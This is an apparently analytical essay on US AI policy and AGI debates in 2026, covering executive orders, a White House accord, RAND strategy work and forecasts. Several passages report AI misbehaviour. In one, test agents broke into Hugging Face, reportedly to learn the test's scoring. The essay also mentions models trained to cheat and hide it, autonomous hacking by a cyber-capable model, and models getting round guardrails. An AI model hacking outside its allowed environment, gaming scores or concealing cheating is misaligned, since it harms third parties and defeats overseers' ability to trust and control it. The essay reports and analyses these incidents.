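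The White House planned to settle the matter with an executive order, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May. The order would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Sacks had attended briefings that week and reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. He then phoned Trump to object, as did Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and Trump called off the signing while executives were on their way to the ceremony. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that.

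Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing would work as a licence in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. These arguments were about regulation, and none of the accounts mentions him repeating his argument of the previous August that AGI was overhyped. He could oppose the order without that argument, which would have been harder to make after Mythos.

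### The order Trump signed

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the cyber defences of military, intelligence and civilian networks. It also required them to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government could share newly found flaws and coordinate repairs, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence. It directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

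The section on frontier models required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop, within 60 days, a classified way of measuring a model's cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners with the government. All of this is voluntary, and Trump specified that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing.

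The main change from the May draft was the cut from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, who had been Vance's counsel, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had won a battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document. The loss of 60 days matters if officials need the time to patch their own systems, but Cooksey was right that the order kept the draft's structure.

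The order gave the intelligence side most of what it wanted, though Commerce kept a consulting role. A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while agencies carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing. He pointed out in a letter from his office (2026) that CAISI's public reports had compared Chinese and American models and exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's. Classified tests may be better informed, but outsiders can't use them to judge whether a company or a skeptic is exaggerating.

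Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Scientific American described a "fundamental shift" away from the hands-off approach, while the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), called the order "light-touch". They were judging it by different standards. A formal process for showing models to the NSA before release was new compared with the March framework, but it was very little compared with drug approval, which Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had briefly proposed as a model.

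### A dangerous capability and AGI

An official could decide that Mythos was dangerous without believing that AI would soon reach AGI by matching people at most cognitive work. The official only had to believe that an AI system could break into computers well enough to threaten banks or hospitals. A system that was superb at hacking could do the same damage to a hospital even if it couldn't run an office or learn a new job.

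Mythos undermined Sacks's claim that people had to prompt a model heavily and check its output at every step, because it carried out a long attack by itself once somebody had started it. It did not refute what he had written in August 2025 about models being "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, since the British researchers chose the target and gave the instruction.

The order is almost entirely about cyber defence. Neither it nor the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions AGI or superintelligence. Officials who expected AGI within a few years would probably have wanted to know when AI could do AI research, since that is how a takeoff would begin, and to see models that companies use internally and never release. The NSA's threshold, unlike the tiers in Harrigan's amendment, covers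 only hacking, and a company that kept its best model to itself would have no duty to tell anyone.

The order fits the security skeptics' views fairly well. It addresses what existing AI can do in cyberspace, as Danzig had urged, and much of it promotes the adoption that Horowitz and Kahn wanted, at least for cyber defence. Their marathon metaphor is harder to reconcile with the order. If one company's model can set off emergency meetings within three days, a government has to follow the frontier closely even if it cares only about adoption.

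Mythos was not the only reason oversight of AI companies increased. Pressure had been building since the winter. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* cites an advocate of AI safeguards who told the New York Times in February that the politics had shifted, partly because models were becoming more capable. It also cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and evidence of models getting round their guardrails. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking that powerful models require government approval before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79 percent wanted the government to test models before release. Insurance Journal reported that Mythos had led the administration to speed up work on AI policy that was already under way.

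Mythos was therefore a cause of the timing and the cyber focus more than of oversight itself. It is still a clearer case of a model changing policy than GPT-5, because within weeks officials met about it, discussed it with its maker and restricted access to it by name. Nothing comparable connects GPT-5 to a decision against oversight.

Dean Ball went further and argued that people who dismissed Mythos as hype were betting against deep learning, which is usually a bad bet. This is unfair to some of them, such as the maintainer of curl, who was reporting what the model had found in his own code. A person can also doubt one company's announcement and still expect AI to keep improving.

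But Ball had a point about where the skill came from. Anthropic had not built Mythos as a hacking tool, and it attributed the model's cyber abilities to general strength in coding and reasoning, which would also be useful in AI research. An official who accepted the British results therefore had some reason to think AGI was closer than it had seemed the previous August. How much closer depends on whether the same abilities carry over to work whose results are harder to check than an exploit, and the tests of Mythos that spring mostly used tasks with easily checked results.

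## The dispute after the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down and promised independent auditors the same access to Anthropic's systems that its employees have. An opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), reports that Sam Altman agreed within an hour and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is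 right".

The break-in fits poorly with Horowitz and Kahn's argument that AI has its effects through slow diffusion. No customer had adopted these agents, yet they got into the systems of a company that had no part in the test. The agents showed skill at hacking, as Claude Mythos already had in April, and OpenAI failed to contain its own experiment, but neither fact shows that AGI was close.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

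The day after Amodei's essay, a reporter at the Irish Open, which Trump was hosting at his golf course in Doonbeg, asked the president whether the industry should slow down. Trump said that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", and complained that negative forces were raising things that would never happen. On Truth Social on 14 September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", alongside the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI* (2026) quotes him saying later that month that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

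Trump denied that AI would destroy humanity, which is different from denying that it will soon match or surpass people, so this alone does not make him a security skeptic. Someone could expect superintelligence by 2029 and also expect it to obey people. His claim that "whoever wins AI wins" is close to the belief that Horowitz and Kahn most wanted Washington to give up. In November 2025, three months after GPT-5's release, he had also signed an executive order that launched a programme for using AI in science and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He would probably not have signed it if he had concluded from GPT-5 that AI was stalling.

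David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, backed Trump on 16 September. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Vice President JD Vance was also suspicious, and spoke of a Trojan horse when AI companies asked the government to regulate them.

Their suspicion has some basis. Lindsay had already pointed out that rules can protect large AI companies from smaller competitors, and a general slowdown would let all of them spend less on data centres. But Altman, Amodei and Musk are bitter rivals, which makes a common plot harder to believe. NDTV also reported in September that Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested, which suggests he gave up money to speak out, though somebody could still have helped him choose the moment.

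The cabinet was divided over AI regulation. According to The Atlantic, as relayed by Raw Story, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were open to it, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the federal government not to interfere. Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's ties with Anthropic because it would not drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing. That dispute was over who controls the models, and an official could take either side regardless of his views on AGI.

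### An accord, a Force and a dialogue

Within two weeks of the "hoax" post, the administration also took a step in the opposite direction. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, it announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Analysts of miscalculation had more reason to welcome this than the other two measures the administration took that autumn. If a swarm of American test agents broke into a Chinese company, the Chinese government would need a way to find out that nobody had ordered the break-in.

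On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it. The same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI, which is consistent with the accord because the companies promised to supervise themselves but not to slow down. The auditor resembles the one Amodei had offered. Amodei had also asked the industry to coordinate its pace and governments to cooperate on doing so, which went much further than the accord.

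Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). Trump's June executive order on frontier models had already favoured the intelligence agencies over the Commerce Department.

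All three measures followed within weeks of the calls to slow down, which suggests that the summer's incidents had some influence. There were other motives. Trump wanted something to show for his summit. When he signed the accord, the midterm elections were five weeks away and most Republican voters were telling pollsters that they wanted the government to test AI models.

Apart from the votes for limits on data centres, the elections had changed little by December. Defense One was already discussing the cancellations and investigations that a Democratic Congress might bring to the Pentagon, but members elected in November don't take their seats until January 2027. The Pentagon's steering committee owes Congress its report on AGI the same month, so the new members will decide whether to press for it.

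### What officials mean by "super intelligence"

In July 2025 the White House published an AI strategy that did not use the words AGI or superintelligence. Fifteen months later it had an accord, a Force and a dialogue named after superintelligence. At first glance, the administration seemed to have accepted the view that Sacks and Krishnan had dismissed.

The evidence points to a change of vocabulary. In its statement on the talks with Washington, China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Washington used "super intelligence" when describing the same meetings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" chips during 2026 fits the same pattern. Regulating a chip that companies already rent by the hour doesn't require a belief about superhuman machines, and the accord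 requires controls from companies now, on systems they already have.

In official use, "super intelligence" seems to be Trump's name for advanced AI in general. An official who picked the term could still believe in actual superintelligence, and Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, so perhaps somebody there took it seriously. But the wording alone can't show that anyone in the administration changed their mind.

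RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* also stretches the word "superintelligence," as officials have. It argues that a "distributed superintelligence" already exists, made up of millions of ordinary models and agents that together can do things no single model can. This is an interesting claim about how AI spreads, but it has almost nothing to do with superintelligence in the usual sense.

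### Planning without a date

In September 2026, RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, the most ambitious attempt to plan for superintelligence in the ordinary sense. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the report, which recommends no single course, as advice to spend money now to keep options open. RAND calls this approach "Freedom of Action".

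RAND sets out seven possible strategies. In three, the United States would live with advanced AI by dominating its development, building it jointly with other countries including China, or coordinating informally and preparing society to absorb accidents. Three more apply if AI is too dangerous to live with. The United States could seek a verified global halt, or it could stop its own frontier work and threaten to destroy foreign projects. If all else failed, it could build hardened settlements where some people could survive. The seventh is acceleration, which leaves safety to markets and rapid trial and error.

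Which strategy is best depends on five uncertainties:

- how close AI is to being more dangerous than it is worth
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist in a stable way
- whether countries can cooperate to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether a government can suppress AI projects, at home or abroad, by controlling the technology

In January, Jake Sullivan and his co-author sorted the future into eight possible worlds using three questions about the pace of progress and about rivals. RAND's first two questions are instead about whether the AI itself is a danger. RAND also asks how near the danger is, not when AGI will arrive. After the Hugging Face incident, a planner could reasonably think that some of the danger was near even if AGI was not.

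An example with invented numbers shows why keeping options open can be worth a lot. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that dangerous AI is close. If the United States accelerates, it gains 10 if the danger is distant and loses 40 if it is close, for an expected loss of 5. If it holds back, it loses 5 if the danger is distant and nothing if it is close, for an expected loss of 3.5. A government that could find out whether the danger was close before choosing would accelerate only when it was distant, for an expected gain of 7. The ability to choose later is therefore worth up to 10.5.

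This depends on officials finding out in time for their choice to matter, and they might not if AI became dangerous through a fast takeoff inside one company. Some options also rule out others. Each advanced chip that reaches China makes it harder for Washington to suppress a Chinese project later, so officials who approve H200 sales are choosing between RAND's strategies even if they don't know about them.

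Clark thinks American AI policy is mostly acceleration, like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts or brakes. He co-founded Anthropic, which was asking that month for a way to slow AI development, but his description fits Trump's statements fairly well.

RAND had been working on the subject before the incidents. Three months after GPT-5's release, Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, set out six strategies and recommended steps that would make sense whichever was right. RAND also ran its "Day After AGI" games throughout the period when doubts about AGI were most common. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, also from RAND, covers 26 of these games, held between June 2025 and February 2026. In them, advances towards AGI outpaced governments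 and players had to respond.

In another series of seven games, players acted as American policymakers while China exploited public anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI facilities. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to decide who was behind the campaign quickly enough to respond. They also thought that hostile propaganda worked, even when unconvincing, because people already distrusted the government and AI companies. The backlash against data centres lends some support to this view. On 16 November, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) added results from games about economic disruption. All these exercises assume that AGI or something like it arrives, so they can reveal gaps in a government's plans but not how likely the government is to need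 those plans.

Other RAND researchers accept much of the skeptics' argument. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want Washington to concentrate on avoiding a disaster on the way to AGI, and they offer no plan for winning the race or slowing it. In a September podcast, RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Karl Mueller warned against assuming that AI competition must end with one state dominating the world. He also said that he and David Frelinger weren't "particularly wedded" to a definition of AGI, because most of their argument applies to any AI considerably more advanced than today's. Congress had worked around the lack of a definition in much the same way when it wrote the steering committee's remit.

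Matan Chorev, who runs RAND's division for global and emerging risks, combined the two positions in an interview that August. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), he says that transformative change is coming, "potentially very soon", but that it's never true that everything changes overnight. He and his colleague Salman Ahmed expect the United States and China to have trouble turning a lead in AI into dominance, because both will still depend on other countries for resources, components and markets. According to the summary of CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit unless somebody has worked out how to get that benefit from better AI.

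The same shift is visible at CNAS. In July 2025 it published an article telling readers to stop obsessing over AGI. A year later it published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops. Think tanks publish people who disagree with one another, so this doesn't prove that anyone at CNAS changed their mind. But by the autumn of 2026, analysts at several of the main institutes were willing to treat AGI as a serious planning problem while doubting that the first country to build it would win everything. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that it would not, but their case against treating AGI as a serious planning problem had lost support.

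### Who was "seriously wrong", and what the forecasts say

The Croxton article in Defense One is the closest thing to a public recantation in the security press. The headline quotes an expert as saying "I was seriously wrong", and the line below gives the reason for concern: AI is speeding up research and might set off a runaway loop. Neither line identifies the expert or the mistake, so the headline can't be counted as a skeptic's conversion. The expert could be a believer who had expected superintelligence in 2030 and now expected it in 2027, or somebody who had been too hopeful about safety. The headline is still good evidence that a defence publication thought its readers should hear about a takeoff.

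Forecasts of AGI still varied widely. One of the shortest came from Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, who told a conference in October that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away (NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*). He also called AI "spiky", already superhuman in much of mathematics but still poor at some kinds of common sense. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if scaling keeps working as many people in the leading companies expect, but that this is "not a given".

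At the end of December 2025, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The revision supported the skeptics who had said in August 2025 that the fastest forecasts looked wrong.

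Their best numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the latest results. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site that uses its own definition of AGI, is much earlier.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Date |
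|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| *AI 2027* group | December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Turner | October 2026 | Superintelligence | Possibly late 2027 or early 2028 |

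Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the date is when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. A system could match people at most cognitive work, and radically change how a defence ministry works, years before it passed that test.

A median of 2050 also allows for AGI arriving sooner. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent. Half of that falls before the median date, which gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. If the chance rose evenly from 2026, which is only an assumption, it would reach about 7 percent by the end of 2030. In the invented example used earlier to weigh Lindsay's argument, modest preparation was worthwhile if the chance of AGI was above 5 percent, and a crash programme to build it only if the chance was above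 50 percent. Even the forecast that skeptics like best would then justify preparing for AGI, but not a Manhattan Project.

The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. People who underestimate benchmark progress could still be right about 2050 if the last occupations turn out to be very hard to automate.

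### The best case for the remaining skeptics

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, still makes the technical argument. He wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* the day after several Anthropic employees said that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He thinks that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that language models are "many, many" key innovations short of it. When the companies reply that their models will find those innovations by improving themselves, he says they are recycling an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s to avoid discussing technical details.

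He is right that "the AI will work it out" is not an explanation. Anyone who forecasts a takeoff should be able to say which parts of AI research a model can already do and what is delaying the rest. But the idea's age is not an argument against it, since people imagined flying machines for centuries before anyone built one.

One of Newport's readers raised a harder objection, that by September 2026 the best models had solved ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. This was slightly overstated. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent in its standard setup and 99.9 percent in one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. Still, even the lower score is far above the best models' results from early 2026, which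 were below 2 percent. A year earlier, Gary Marcus had cited GPT-5's 9.9 percent on the previous version of the test as a sign of trouble. The puzzles were designed to expose models that do well only on what they have seen before, so skeptics can no longer use low scores on them as evidence of that weakness in the best models.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a more specific objection. In September he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that a system needs to predict how its actions will affect the physical world, and that text is a poor way to learn this. That would explain why models are better at mathematics than at common sense. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative, so he too has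 a commercial interest. Even if he is right about language models, AGI could still arrive soon if his own approach works.

Skeptics also apply the diffusion argument to the military. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, doubts that armed forces could simply fit a superintelligent computer into strategic documents that took twenty years to write (Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). Like the earlier diffusion arguments, this one applies much more to armies than to small teams of hackers.

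The most useful skeptical essay for a security official is probably the one in the Breakthrough Journal. Its two writers have spent their careers arguing against apocalyptic environmentalism. They say they have no special knowledge of AI, and they doubt that it is close to being conscious or acting on its own motives. But they write that software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage. They want governments to worry about what people could do with AI, such as making a biological weapon, and much less about extinction.

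They explain the Hugging Face attack without attributing intent to the agents. OpenAI had rewarded its models in training when they cheated without getting caught, which taught them to cheat and to hide it. It then gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, put them in a badly secured environment, and deliberately switched off the safeguards that its commercial products have. The agents had learned from human writing, and they used methods that human hackers have used for decades. The writers compare such tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft until something fails, and point out that every well-known incident happened in a test.

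This explanation is plausible, and it should reassure people who were afraid that the agents had "woken up". It is less reassuring about safety, because many people who worry about misaligned AI fear that training will accidentally reward deception. They worry about a machine that has learned the wrong lesson and is good at hiding it, whether or not it is conscious. The comparison with test flights is also less comforting because the agents did not stay within the test environment.

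The writers go further and call misalignment incoherent, because people apply the term both to a model that follows an instruction to build a weapon and to one that ignores an instruction not to hack. But in both cases the model goes against someone whose wishes it should have respected, whether its developer, its user or anyone else. The writers are more convincing when they say that there is no single human will for an AI to be aligned with, since armies want weapons that kill people and most other users don't.

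They are right to dislike extinction as a standard. A 2025 RAND study found that nuclear war was unlikely to cause human extinction because there aren't enough usable warheads, though it could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. A government that prepared only for extinction would prepare for the wrong things, and it would still have many serious threats to prepare for even if it dismissed extinction.

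### From forecasts to motives

In August 2025 Sacks and Krishnan had made claims about AI itself and how fast it was improving. In an MIT Technology Review article, translated into Slovene as *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, Lovely described how such statements, the bubble and GPT-5 had put people who fear an AI catastrophe on the defensive. After Mythos, Sacks also questioned Anthropic's motives, and by September 2026 motives had become his main subject.

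Better models are one likely reason. Saying that AI had disappointed everyone was much easier in the week of GPT-5's broken router than in the month of Astra's launch. Another is that Sacks was answering a different claim. His opponents in 2025 were saying that AGI was coming soon, and by September 2026 many of them were saying that it might kill everyone, which invites the reply that they're exaggerating. The accusation wasn't new. Lindsay had made it in 2025, and Lovely mentions critics who had long called AGI a scam that distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Those critics mostly want more regulation, so Sacks had picked up an argument from the other side of the debate.

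Researchers such as Newport and LeCun have changed their position much less. Newport rejects the idea of a ploy. He allows that OpenAI's plan to sell shares may have pressured it to do well on a hacking test. But the more he talks to people connected with these companies, the more he thinks they sincerely believe they are in a race to build superintelligence. He finds that worse, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning will take risks that an ordinary business would not. He therefore wants the government to intervene, while Sacks and Trump treat the call for intervention as part of the ploy.

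Two people who both think the fear of superintelligence is overblown can give a security official opposite advice. Officials could check the older claim, that AGI is not near, against the next model, but no benchmark score can settle whether Amodei means what he says. Even if officials learned for certain that he didn't, they would still have to decide what to do about agents that break into other companies' computers.
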